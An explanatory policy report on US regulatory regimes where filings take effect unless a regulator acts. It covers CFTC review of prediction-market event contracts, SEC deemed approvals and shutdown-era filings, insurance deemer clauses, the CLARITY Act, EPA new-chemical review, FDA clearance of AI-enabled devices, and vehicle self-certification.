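Between 2006 and 2020, exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. They listed 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, or more than six every business day. But the CFTC's staff has shrunk to 21% below its ten-year average. *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that officials with industry connections cut the agency's workforce and purged career officials.

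Even with as many staff as before, the agency would have about a twelfth as much time for each new event contract as it had in 2021, unless it moved people from other work.

Other counts differ, probably because one filing can cover many contracts. The CFTC puts the 2021 figure at more than 220 and says over 8,000 event contracts were trading in May 2026. On one of the largest prediction markets, the average number of contracts available each day rose from about 1,600 in April 2025 to 162,000 a year later. By any of these counts, contracts have multiplied far faster than an agency could hire staff to review them.

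Reviewing these contracts probably takes less work than their number suggests, though. A contract on next week's game may differ from last week's only in the teams and the date, so a reviewer who has examined one may need little time for the next. Event contracts are also a tiny part of the markets the CFTC oversees. Trading in them exceeded $25 billion in 2025, while the futures market had a notional value of around $31 trillion.

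Prediction markets reach many more ordinary people than barge freight futures do. In December 2025, 1.55 million customer accounts traded about $6 billion in sports contracts alone, according to CFTC figures in Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026).

### Warnings and stays in 2026

In 2026 the CFTC paid more attention to how exchanges used self-certification. On 12 March its Division of Market Oversight issued Staff Letter 26-08, which gave exchanges guidance on event contracts. On the same day, the agency asked for public comments ahead of new rules (Dechert, *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, 2026). In June it introduced a consolidated filing tool, which may make filings easier to submit and sort but does not remove the need to read them.

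In July, CFTC staff criticised "Broad Template Certifications" in Staff Letter 26-22. These filings each cover many variations of a contract, even if the variations settle differently or rely on different data. The CFTC's rules allow an exchange to certify a class of contracts together, but each class should refer to a specific contract that the exchange has already certified, with identical pricing sources and methods. Staff warned that they might recommend a stay, or make exchanges withdraw a broad filing and resubmit the contracts.

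In another letter in August, staff reported a rise in deficient filings for incentive programmes, which reward traders for activity on an exchange. In a September letter, they discussed contracts on whether people will mention something, attend an event or interact with someone. Staff said they might presume such contracts to be readily susceptible to manipulation. A speaker, for example, can decide the outcome of a bet by saying one word.

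The agency also began to stop contracts. In July it stayed a round-the-clock crude oil contract from CME, the largest US futures exchange group, so its scrutiny extended beyond prediction markets. In late October it stayed sports contracts at two exchanges and opened proceedings on whether their certifications were false. The National Law Review (2026) describes both orders.

In one case, an exchange filed a single certification for contracts on professional basketball statistics. It covered both bets on a team's total points over a whole game and bets on which player would be first to record a particular statistic, even within one quarter. The CFTC thought these carried different risks and needed separate analysis. Fixing a team's total would take a great deal of coordination, while one player might be able to arrange an early shot. The agency asked the exchange to resubmit the contracts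 individually or in smaller groups.

The other order concerned weekly contracts on whether any professional football game would end with a historically rare score. The CFTC questioned whether these were swaps. The Act's definition covers contracts on events "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence", and the exchange had described the commercial purpose only in general terms. The CFTC did not decide whether contracts on sports scores could ever meet the definition.

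Neither dispute seems to involve a lie about the facts. The exchanges had certified that their contracts comply with the Act, so a certification can be false because the exchange got the law wrong, even if every fact in the filing is correct. This makes the stay power broader than the words "false certification" suggest. The orders also require the exchanges to show that their contracts comply, whereas under the Special Rule the CFTC must itself find that a contract is contrary to the public interest. The exchanges had until 18 and 19 November to answer, after which the CFTC would decide whether the certifications were false.

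In November EconoTimes reported that the CFTC was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of proposed contracts. Kalshi said the matter involved weather-related submissions, and Politico reported that charges could come soon. If Kalshi did not properly notify the CFTC, the problem is more basic than a poor certification, because the agency cannot review a contract without proper notice of it.

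### Does anyone read the certifications?

The National Law Review argues that the staff letters show the CFTC reads self-certifications closely, and that the October stays should dispel some observers' complaint that the agency lets them take effect with little scrutiny.

The stays show that staff read some filings in detail. The basketball order distinguishes between types of statistic within one certification, and the football order cites a particular weakness in the exchange's explanation. Staff could also hardly have noticed the rise in deficient incentive filings without reading them.

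But two stays are weak evidence about the thousands of other event contracts on the market. The agency would issue few stays if nearly all certifications were sound, but also if staff read hardly any of them. Someone would need to examine a random sample of listed contracts in depth to find out which is true. The staff letters partly support the critics, because if exchanges were bundling dissimilar contracts into one filing often enough to need a public warning, some of those filings had probably already led to trading.

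Critics had a stronger case before July. In June the Congressional Research Service noted that the CFTC's current leadership had not opened any reviews under Rule 40.11. Sports contracts reportedly made up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi, and the CFTC's own proposal treated them as gaming, one of the categories Congress had told it to consider.

This inaction may have been more a policy choice than neglect. In February 2026 the CFTC (2026) withdrew a 2024 proposal to ban event contracts in the five categories. Its chair, Michael Selig, called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation", meaning that the agency had overstepped by judging whether products deserve to exist. An agency with this view might review a sports contract carefully and still see no reason to intervene.

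"Autopilot" therefore seems too strong for the second half of 2026, when the agency was clearly selecting some filings for scrutiny. It better describes the preceding year, when the number of contracts grew enormously and the agency opened no public-interest reviews. The increased scrutiny also came after the contracts had become popular, and a product is harder to stop once more than a million people have accounts to trade it.

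### The final rule of December 2026

The final rule of 4 December changes what the CFTC considers in a public-interest review and how the review works. The rule will take effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

Under the new rule, a contract falls within the Special Rule only if its outcome depends on something that happens in one of the five activities. This follows the court's reasoning in the Kalshi case. Gaming means an activity that people take part in for recreation or entertainment, with rules and measurable results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. This covers a football game but not an election. The CFTC weighs a covered contract's value for hedging and price discovery against risks such as manipulation and the misuse of confidential information.

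The CFTC expects to block the vast majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war. For sports, the June proposal favoured contracts on the result of a game and disfavoured those on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, single plays and games below college level. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the final rule also distinguishes broad sports results from individual actions during a game, where the risk of manipulation is higher.

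Under the timetable EconoTimes gives, a review must begin within ten days of a contract's listing. The agency must give the exchange its written concerns by day 15, and the exchange can respond with changes or safeguards by day 30. If the general counsel agrees, the director of the Division of Market Oversight can send the commissioners a recommendation by day 60. The exchange can answer by day 70, and the commissioners can issue a final order by day 90. Only the exchange can request or agree to an extension.

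If the CFTC issues no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay listed, as the agency had proposed in June. Under the 2011 rule, the CFTC had to issue an order whether or not it allowed the contract. A split vote, a staff shortage or a decision not to act will now favour the exchange.

In September, Shaw objected that this part of the proposal would turn the agency's failure to review a contract into an affirmative approval by default, making it harder for a future CFTC to reverse course. The new procedure looks more like no-objection clearance than deemed approval, but Shaw's concern about a future CFTC applies either way. If a review must begin within ten days of listing, new commissioners would seem unable to review a contract their predecessors had let through, even if they thought it harmful.

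Regulators would still have other powers, including a stay for false certification, an enforcement action or a new rule. The first two work only if the contract or the exchange has broken another requirement. Congress wrote the Special Rule for contracts that meet every other requirement but are still contrary to the public interest. For those contracts, the ten-day limit could matter a great deal, and staff would have to spot them quickly among thousands of others.

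The timetable also works poorly for some event contracts. A contract on a football game six days away will settle before the agency's written concerns are due, and a weekly series could run about a dozen times before a final order. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) noted that under the proposal, contracts could trade before the agency found them contrary to the public interest. An order might still stop later contracts in the series, but it would come too late for people who had already lost money.

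The rule may also weaken state gambling law as a check on sports contracts. States argue that prediction markets run illegal gambling businesses that avoid state taxes and let minors take part. The federal government replies that the contracts are swaps under the CFTC's authority. Courts have ruled both ways, and the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) quotes Kalshi's general counsel, Yaakov Roth, who called the final rule a "game-changer" for these cases. Roth argues that sports contracts now clearly fall under the federal provision on gaming, which leaves the decision to the CFTC. If the courts agree, an exchange could certify a sports contract on Monday and offer it nationwide on Tuesday, and states that require a licence for sports betting could not stop it.

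## Where else in finance does a filing take effect unless the regulator acts?

US securities law and many state insurance laws let a filing take effect if the regulator doesn't act by a deadline, and a bill on digital assets would do the same. The CFTC has one business day before a new futures contract can trade, but the regulators in these regimes have weeks or months. They can often get more time, because the law lets them extend the deadline or the applicant waives it or withdraws the filing. Deadlines therefore expire less often than you would expect from reading the statutes, though several expired in the autumn of 2025.

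### Exchange rules: 45 days that can become 240

A stock exchange writes its own rules, including those on which products it will list. Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires it to file each proposed rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets the timetable, which starts on the day the proposal is published.

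| Deadline | What the SEC must do by then |
|---|---|
| Day 45 | Approve, disapprove, or open proceedings on whether to disapprove |
| Day 90 | The same, if the SEC has published reasons for an extension or the exchange has agreed to one |
| Day 180 | Approve or disapprove, if the SEC opened proceedings |
| Day 240 | The same, if the SEC has extended the proceedings |

If the SEC misses the applicable deadline for deciding on an exchange's proposed rule change, the law treats the change as approved. This is odd because the SEC must disapprove a change unless it finds the change consistent with the law, so if it cannot decide, it should refuse.

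The statute prevents the SEC from pushing back its deadline by delaying publication of a proposal. Once an exchange posts its proposal on its own website, the SEC has 15 days to send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If it doesn't, the timetable runs from the website posting.

In August 2025, for example, the SEC extended its proceedings on a proposal to list a 21Shares fund that would hold the cryptocurrency Solana, and the exchange withdrew the proposal on 26 September, according to the SEC's list of exchange filings. The exchange probably withdrew it because the SEC approved generic listing standards for such funds that month, so a fund that met them no longer needed its own rule change.

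SEC staff approved an exchange's proposal for another crypto fund in July 2025, but a stay kept the approval from taking effect while the commissioners reviewed it. The commissioners approved the fund in an order published in November. Section 19(b) sets no deadline for their review, so a stay of a staff approval can keep a product off the market after the statutory timetable has ended.

The SEC sometimes lets the deadline expire. An SEC notice of 18 November 2025 lists 16 rule changes that were deemed approved this way between 20 October and 15 November. Ten would let exchanges list options on funds that hold commodities or similar assets. Five concerned equipment services in exchanges' data centres, and one extended a programme for retail investors' orders to shares priced below a dollar.

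A government shutdown kept most SEC staff away from 1 October to 12 November, which probably explains much of this. But the dates in the notice show that ten of the 16 changes lapsed on day 240, after the SEC had opened proceedings and used every extension. Seven of those ten lapsed on 14 and 15 November, just after staff returned. That left little time to write seven orders, but the SEC had already had the proposals for about eight months.

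The deadlines for the other six passed on day 45 or day 180, when the law still allowed the SEC more time. WorkTraining, a website that summarises agency notices, reports that the SEC extended its deadline for other exchange filings and cited the shutdown. The SEC may have been content to let the six take effect, or it may have overlooked them. Its notice gives no reason. The SEC's *Notice of Deemed Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* records an earlier lapse, on listing rules for two types of fund.

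### Share offerings and the 20-day rule

A company that wants to sell securities to the public must usually file a registration statement, which describes its business, its finances and the risks to investors. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, the statement takes effect on the 20th day after filing unless the SEC chooses an earlier date. Under this no-objection clearance, the SEC does not approve the investment, and the Act makes it unlawful to tell buyers that it has.

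Most companies give up the 20-day deadline as soon as they file. They include a "delaying amendment", a standard paragraph that postpones the effective date until the SEC declares the filing effective. They do this partly because SEC staff usually send comments, and revising the filing in response restarts the 20 days unless the SEC consents to the revision. Companies also like to set the share price just before the sale, and Rule 430A, which lets them leave the price out of the filing, normally applies only if the SEC declares the filing effective.

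The SEC can also block or suspend the statement of a company that insists on the deadline. It can block a statement that is plainly incomplete or inaccurate if it gives notice within ten days of filing and offers a hearing. At any later time, it can issue a stop order suspending a statement that is untrue or misleading about something important. Refusing to cooperate with the SEC's examination is also a ground for a stop order.

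During the shutdown, few staff were available to declare filings effective. A company could wait for the government to reopen, or remove the delaying amendment and let the 20 days run. On 9 October SEC staff made the second option easier by saying they would not recommend enforcement against companies that left out the pricing information.

Several crypto funds took the 20-day route. Bloomberg Law's *New Crypto ETFs Launch in Crowded Field Despite SEC Shutdown* (2025) reported that the asset manager Bitwise launched a Solana fund on 28 October, and that funds holding the cryptocurrencies Litecoin and Hedera began trading the same day. Grayscale's Solana fund was due the next day. Only weeks earlier, the generic listing standards had removed the need for individual exchange rules. Without those standards, the funds would still have been waiting for exchange rules after their registration statements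 took effect.

The SEC had previously made sure that competing crypto funds started trading on the same day, as ten Bitcoin funds did in January 2024. But this time Bitwise gained an advantage by updating its filing first, according to Crypto in America's *Crypto ETFs Beat the Shutdown*.

The SEC seems to have been willing to let these funds take effect without its approval. Its chair, Paul Atkins, publicly welcomed companies' use of the 20-day route. Staff had probably seen much of the material before the shutdown, because the issuers added the new language to amended versions of earlier filings. The SEC might also have been able to intervene, since Morrison Foerster's *What to Know About the Effect of the U.S. Government Shutdown* notes that the agency may be able to issue a stop order even while closed.

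When staff returned on 13 November, they faced more than 900 registration statements filed during the shutdown. Morrison (2025), in *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*, reproduces their instructions. Companies that had removed the delaying amendment did not need to restore it, and their statements would still take effect after 20 days. The usual liability for false or misleading statements still applied. Goodwin's *Division of Corporation Finance Guidance on Operations After the Government Shutdown* (2025) points out that staff had warned in October that they might ask companies to restore the amendment, but left this warning out of the November guidance.

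Companies that had kept the delaying amendment, as the SEC preferred, could wait longer than those that hadn't, because staff took their filings in the order received. The figure of 900 covers both groups, so it can't be used to count the statements that took effect without anyone at the SEC reading them.

### Funds that agree to wait

Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on an exchange like company stock, often register under a different rule, which lets a company that already runs funds add a new one by amending its existing registration. The amendment usually takes effect automatically after 75 days.

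In February 2026 Roundhill, Bitwise and GraniteShares used this route for funds that would invest in event contracts. The 75 days were due to end in early May, but the SEC asked for more detail about how the funds would work and what information investors would get, and the funds went on hold. InvestmentNews' *SEC seeks comment on prediction-market ETFs after May pause* (2026) explains that the agency currently relies on issuers to delay their funds voluntarily. GraniteShares' chief executive accepted that innovative products often need extra review.

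The SEC's *Request for Comment on Novel ETFs* (2026), issued on 30 June, asks the public whether these arrangements still work. The SEC acknowledged that some filings raise issues that are hard to resolve within 60 or 75 days, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie, *SEC Requests Public Comment on Novel Exchange Traded Funds* (2026). *The SEC Seeks Novel Ideas for Novel ETFs* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, lists the changes under consideration: longer periods, a power for the SEC to delay a fund, and a requirement that funds disclose unresolved staff concerns. The SEC also asked about confidential consultation before filing.

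An automatic deadline rewards whoever files first, which is part of the problem. SEC staff have seen nearly identical filings arrive in quick succession, and the request suggests that AI may be making them much faster to copy. This gives reviewers more to read, although a true copy should take less time than the original. It also makes it harder for the SEC to rely on voluntary delays. The SEC may be able to persuade three established fund companies to wait, but if thirty have filed, one of them may risk a dispute with the regulator to be first.

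SIFMA AMG, a trade group for asset managers, wants the SEC to use its existing tools and keep favouring automatic effectiveness within a reasonable time. A predictable launch date helps a company arrange marketing, staff and trading partners. K&L Gates also objects that the SEC never precisely defined "novel", so a fund company cannot be sure whether its product would face a longer review. That objection seems right, but it is an argument for a better definition, and a fund with an untested structure may still need more than 75 days of review.

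### Insurance rates and the "deemer"

US states regulate insurance prices to stop insurers from charging too much, discriminating unfairly, or charging so little that they cannot pay claims. Their laws differ mainly in when an insurer may start using a new rate.

Under prior approval, the insurer files the rate and waits for the regulator's decision. Under file-and-use, it files the rate and can then use it without approval, sometimes after a short waiting period. Under use-and-file, it starts charging the rate and then files it within a set number of days. In the last two systems, the regulator can still reject the rate later, but customers may already have paid it.

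Under many prior approval laws, a "deemer" clause treats a filing as approved if the regulator doesn't act within a set period, often 30 or 60 days. So although prior approval sounds like the strictest of the three systems, it can work much like file-and-use with a waiting period if the regulator is slow enough.

One of the best-known deemer clauses is in California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988. It replaced a system in which insurers set most rates without approval. An insurer must now apply to the state's insurance commissioner and prove that its proposed rate is justified. The commissioner notifies the public, and the application counts as approved 60 days later unless the commissioner decides to hold a hearing. Consumers can request a hearing within 45 days of the notice, and the commissioner must grant it if the proposed increase exceeds 7% for personal insurance, such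 as home or car cover. Insurers have often asked for increases of 6.9%, just below the level at which consumers can force a hearing.

A second deadline falls 180 days after the commissioner receives the application, with exceptions for cases such as a hearing already under way. In principle, then, an insurer should rarely wait more than six months.

But insurers often waive the deadline. If the department's staff still have questions as day 60 approaches, the commissioner can call a hearing instead of approving the rate or letting it take effect. The insurer must then defend its rate before a judge, perhaps against a consumer group whose costs it may have to pay. The waiver is legally voluntary, but refusing it is likely to lead to this slower and more expensive procedure, so most insurers would rather keep negotiating.

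Machine-learning models make these reviews harder. Insurers have long used generalised linear models, which give each factor, such as a driver's age, a visible weight in the price. An actuary can check whether each weight is statistically sound and makes sense. A gradient-boosted model adds up the results of many small decision trees. A driver's age may affect the price differently in hundreds of them, so reviewers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as rankings of which factors matter most and charts of how the price changes when one factor does.

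The deemer clause generally gives the regulator the same number of days to review either kind of model. The actual review time depends heavily on how many rounds of questions the regulator sends, and in many states the days stop counting once it asks a question. A small insurance department may have no one who can judge the answers.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, tries to fill that gap. In 2020 it adopted a white paper on reviewing predictive models, with a list of the information a regulator should request, and it later added guidance for tree-based models. Its specialists can also examine a model at a state's request and write a technical report, though the state still decides whether to approve the rate. Since insurers often file the same model in many states, one report can save dozens of departments from repeating the review,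 or from letting the deadline pass because they cannot do it.

The NAIC also issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, which many states have adopted. It tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems and warns that regulators may ask for the records. This helps regulators investigate a rate already in use, but it doesn't give them more days to review the rate before it takes effect.

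### Why applicants give up their deadline

Applicants waive the deadline in California and in share offerings for the same reason. They have a legal right to proceed if the regulator stays silent, but the regulator can respond with something worse than a delay. Once applicants waive the deadline, they effectively need affirmative approval, even if the statute calls the process something else.

This explains why so many companies stopped waiving the deadline in October 2025, when the SEC was mostly closed. A deadline helps applicants most when the agency is least able to review their filings. Companies that kept their delaying amendments faced an indefinite wait, and those that dropped them must have thought a stop order unlikely.

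The exchange rule changes fit the pattern less well. The SEC took all the time it could on ten of the 16, as the pattern predicts, but then let them take effect. The cap on extensions seems to matter. An insurer can keep waiving a deadline for as long as it wants to negotiate, but the SEC's deadline on a rule change can't be extended past day 240, even if the exchange consents. The SEC then has to decide, persuade the exchange to withdraw and refile, or let the change be deemed approved.

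It is harder to establish how often each of these happens. Agencies publish notices of extensions and deemed approvals, but an applicant may waive the deadline with just a standard paragraph or an email. So when a regime has very few deemed approvals, it can be hard to tell whether its staff are quick or nearly every applicant has agreed to wait.

### The CLARITY Act

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, would use a certification to help determine how US law treats a digital token. The House of Representatives passed it 294 to 134 in July 2025. The bill would divide oversight of digital assets between the SEC and the CFTC, and it would loosen some of its rules once a token's blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain, is "mature". Under the House text, a blockchain is mature if no person or group under common control controls it.

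The reasoning is that buyers of a new token depend on the people building the system, much as shareholders depend on a company's managers, and so need similar disclosures. If nobody is in charge any longer, there is less to disclose. Insiders would also face fewer limits on selling their tokens after the system matures, so they have a strong reason to want the certification.

Under the House text, someone connected with the project, such as the token's issuer, would certify to the SEC that the system is mature. The certification would take effect unless the SEC rebutted it within 60 days. The bill sets out ways to meet the test, including open-source code and no person or group holding 20% or more of the tokens.

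The House certification was only one of the approaches before Congress. In January 2026 the Senate Agriculture Committee advanced its own bill on the CFTC's role. The Senate Banking Committee's drafts relied on a different concept, the "ancillary asset", for tokens whose value depends on their creators' efforts.

If the certification became law, the SEC would probably try to get more time, as it does elsewhere. FIT21, an earlier House bill from 2024, provided for a 60-day period and a stay of up to 120 more days if a certification was inadequate or raised novel or complex issues. Even without a stay, the SEC could tell a project that it will rebut the certification unless the project withdraws it and refiles later.

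Sixty days may be enough to read the code and the project's account of how it makes decisions. Finding out who owns the tokens could take much longer, because one person can hold them at many anonymous addresses. The certifier may know about such holdings when the SEC does not, and a group that has hidden its control has a strong incentive to stay silent until the 60 days are over.

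## How do product-safety regulators use these mechanisms?

US regulators of chemicals, medical products, cars and aircraft also use waiting periods and self-certification, even though a mistake can injure people before anyone notices. How well these systems protect people depends on who checks the product before it is used and what the regulator can do afterward.

| Product | Who decides beforehand | If the regulator says nothing | Main power afterwards |
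|---|---|---|---|
| New chemicals, until 2016 | The maker, unless the regulator objected within 90 days | Production could begin | Restricting or banning the chemical |
| New chemicals, since 2016 | The regulator | Production cannot begin | Restricting or banning the chemical |
| Drug trials | The sponsor, unless the regulator objects within 30 days | The trial may begin | A clinical hold |
| Most moderate-risk medical devices | The regulator | Sales cannot begin | A recall |
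| Cars | The maker | Nothing changes, since sales need no answer | A recall |
| Airliners | The regulator, relying on findings by the maker's staff | The aircraft cannot enter service | Grounding the fleet |

### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set up no-objection clearance for new chemicals. A company could start production 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted against it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal finding on about 20% of filings. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review and let the chemicals go to market.

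The 20% understates the share of filings that staff reviewed, because they presumably looked at the others at least briefly before dropping them. But they made no finding that those chemicals were safe, and the EPA had little power to act if one turned out to be dangerous. In 1989 it banned most uses of asbestos, but two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail. The EPA did not complete another asbestos ban until 2024, and *Pesticides and Chemicals 2025 Annual Report* (Prero, Culleen and colleagues, 2025) notes that it still faced legal challenges the following year.

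Since Congress passed the Lautenberg Act in 2016, a company can no longer start making a new chemical just because the EPA hasn't responded in time. The EPA must first make a finding on the chemical's risks and take any action that the finding requires. It still has 90 days to do so, but if it misses the deadline, the company is entitled to a refund of its fee and must keep waiting.

The table uses figures from *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The figures cover the standard notices that companies file before making a chemical. The last column is calculated from GAO's counts of the EPA's decisions.

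| Year of decision | Reviews that took 90 days or less | Reviews that took 181 days or more | Chemicals allowed without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 12% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 27% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 82% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 55% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 42% |

Some reviews took much longer than six months. In May 2022 the EPA was still reviewing 10% of the notices it had received in 2018.

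The EPA, however, says it has rarely missed a deadline, because companies can voluntarily suspend the 90-day period. It told GAO that it had obtained suspensions in almost all cases, and it found only 22 exceptions in six years. Companies have even less leverage here than the Californian insurers that waive their deadline, since the end of the 90 days would not let them start production. The EPA can also extend the period itself, but it must publish its reasons, and a court can review them. By the time of GAO's audit, it had done this once, because of a government shutdown.

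The EPA blames its delays in reviewing new chemicals mainly on a lack of staff. It estimates that making a finding on every filing increased its workload about fivefold, while its funding for chemicals stayed roughly level for six years. In June 2022, its new chemicals division had two human health assessors. Companies also cause some of the delay. When they send missing information late, the EPA often has to redo its assessment, which can add months.

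The EPA still has a backlog. On 1 July 2025 it had 540 cases under review, including requests for exemptions, although about a third were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 584 in January 2026 and 571 in June. Prero and colleagues see some promising signs. The EPA took less than six months on average to review 18 chemicals that it both received and decided in the 2025 fiscal year, while its average review takes years. But any review that starts and finishes in the same fiscal year must take less than a year, so this is weak evidence that the EPA has become faster.

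The EPA also restricts many of the chemicals it reviews, though the table shows that the share has varied widely under the same statute. The law requires the EPA to make a finding, but the agency's policy largely determines how strict that finding is. From the 2016 reform to July 2025, the EPA allowed 787 chemicals or new uses without restrictions and 1,016 with them. It blocked 23, some of them only until the company did more tests. Companies withdrew another 473 notices, some of which the EPA might have refused.

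The reform's effect on safety is harder to judge because these figures measure delays and decisions, not harm. Under the old law the EPA made formal findings on only about a fifth of filings, and since 2016 it has restricted or blocked more than half of the chemicals it has decided on. If the chemicals are similar, the old system let through many that the EPA would restrict today. But some of today's restrictions may be unnecessary. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports testimony from Richard Engler, a chemist speaking for an industry coalition. Engler said the EPA restricts even biodegradable substances whose risk is low enough to qualify them for its own list of safer ingredients.

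Industry groups told GAO that delay also harms safety, because new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace. An environmental group replied that the law exists to ensure a thorough evaluation, so nobody should judge the EPA by its speed. Both could be right, depending on the chemical. A slow review of a new solvent protects workers if the solvent is hazardous, but keeps them exposed to the old one if it is safer.

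Companies filed 593 notices with the EPA in 2015 but only 154 in 2025, a fragrance company's regulatory director told a House hearing in January 2026. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group, told the same hearing that 70% of its members had introduced new chemicals outside the United States because of the delays, according to Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). The reform probably explains part of the fall, but these figures don't show how much is due to other reasons for moving research abroad.

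The hearing concerned a draft bill to amend the law. Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) lists its main changes. The draft would limit voluntary suspensions and make the head of the EPA personally issue a statement about each late review. It would also narrow the EPA's finding by having the agency assess only the uses that the company identifies, whereas it must now consider other reasonably foreseeable uses as well. If a company identified only factory use for a solvent, for example, the EPA would not assess its use at home. None of the listed changes would bring back approval by silence.

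A Senate draft followed in March. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, warned senators that about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in the past year and that the agency could not carry out changes without more resources. By September Congress had postponed the amendments and extended only the EPA's power to charge fees, until 11 December, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

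### Drug trials and medical devices

The FDA lets a drug trial begin if it doesn't object within 30 days, but a company cannot start selling a medical device just because the FDA is late in deciding. Most moderate-risk devices, such as infusion pumps and software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, reach the market through the 510(k) process, named after a section of US food and drug law. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, then wait for the FDA to issue an order confirming this.

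The FDA aims to decide nearly all 510(k) filings within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. If it misses this target, it tells the company which issues remain, and the company keeps waiting. The 510(k) process used to work more like the old chemicals law. Companies had to notify the FDA 90 days before marketing a device and could go ahead if they heard nothing, until Congress required them in 1990 to wait for the FDA's order.

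The two rules differ mainly because a trial exposes fewer people and has other safeguards. An early drug trial may involve a few dozen volunteers, who must normally give informed consent. An ethics board must approve the trial, so someone other than the sponsor has reviewed it even if the FDA has not. The sponsor must also report unexpected serious reactions quickly, and the FDA can impose a clinical hold at any time. A device on general sale may reach thousands of patients who never agreed to take part in a test, and a recall has to reach every hospital that bought one.

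The FDA treats device trials much like drug trials. A company can generally begin testing a high-risk device on patients after 30 days if the FDA hasn't objected and an ethics board has approved. So a company can treat the FDA's silence as permission to test a drug or device, but usually not to sell one. The medical gases described earlier are an exception.

An FDA order is less informative when the review behind it is light, as it was in *Lohr*. Most AI-enabled devices use the 510(k) route, which often doesn't require companies to test the device on patients.

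An August 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that 60 of them were associated with 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The lead author, Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

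The 60 recalled devices are about 6% of the total, and the share will probably rise, since companies had only just started selling some of the others. Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing patient data and 2.0 for those tested on new patients. But recall counts varied so much that a few devices with many recalls could account for much of the difference.

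Other evidence on validation is also uncertain. In an analysis of 903 AI-enabled devices, those with no information about clinical studies were an estimated 39% more likely to be recalled at any given time. The plausible range ran from 16% less likely to about three and a half times as likely, so the data are compatible with no difference. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the *JAMA Health Forum* study but accounted for 92% of the recalls, which may be because more hospitals use their products and notice the faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

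Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A company may recall software for a minor fault and fix it with an update, while a device that misses tumours without anyone noticing may never be recalled. Even so, the study shows that an agency can answer every filing and still clear products that their makers have to correct within months.

The maker has more discretion after the FDA clears a device, because it decides whether a change could significantly affect safety and so needs a new filing. Since 2022 the FDA has also been able to approve a plan for future changes, and a company that follows the plan can update its software without asking the FDA again. This suits AI products, which companies update often, but the company judges whether each update fits the plan.

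In 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. These devices are a poor fit for the 510(k) route. A program that flags strokes gives one of a few possible answers, so reviewers can compare its error rate with an older program's. But a chatbot that advises patients can produce almost any text, and there may be no older device to compare it with.

### Cars and automated driving

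US carmakers certify their own vehicles under a 1966 law. The maker attaches a label stating that the car meets federal safety standards, and can then sell it without waiting for approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency buys and tests some models afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. In Europe, a national authority must approve each type of car before sale, usually after an outside technical service has tested it or witnessed the tests.

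Self-certification works better for cars than it would for many products because US law requires the safety standards to be objective. If a standard sets a maximum stopping distance from a given speed, NHTSA can test a car on a track. A carmaker that certifies falsely runs a real risk that someone will repeat the test.

The system is weaker against defects that no standard covers. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because their ignition switches could slip, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. A compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths. Some company engineers had known of problems with the switch for about a decade. NHTSA could have ordered a recall if it had identified the defect. Its staff had looked at crashes in which airbags failed but decided against a formal investigation.

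Automated driving falls largely outside the standards, because none of them sets out how well software must drive. The maker of a robotaxi certifies its brakes and lights, but not its ability to detect pedestrians. If the car has ordinary controls and meets the existing standards, no federal agency has to approve it before it drives itself, though some states require a permit. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled its fleet's software the following month. The company later admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report about the crash.

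European regulators have to examine driving software before they approve it. Under EU rules from 2022, they assess how the maker of a fully automated vehicle manages safety, and they also test the vehicle.

Two bills in Congress would require a safety case, which falls between the American and European approaches. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, defines a safety case as a structured argument that a particular system is safe.

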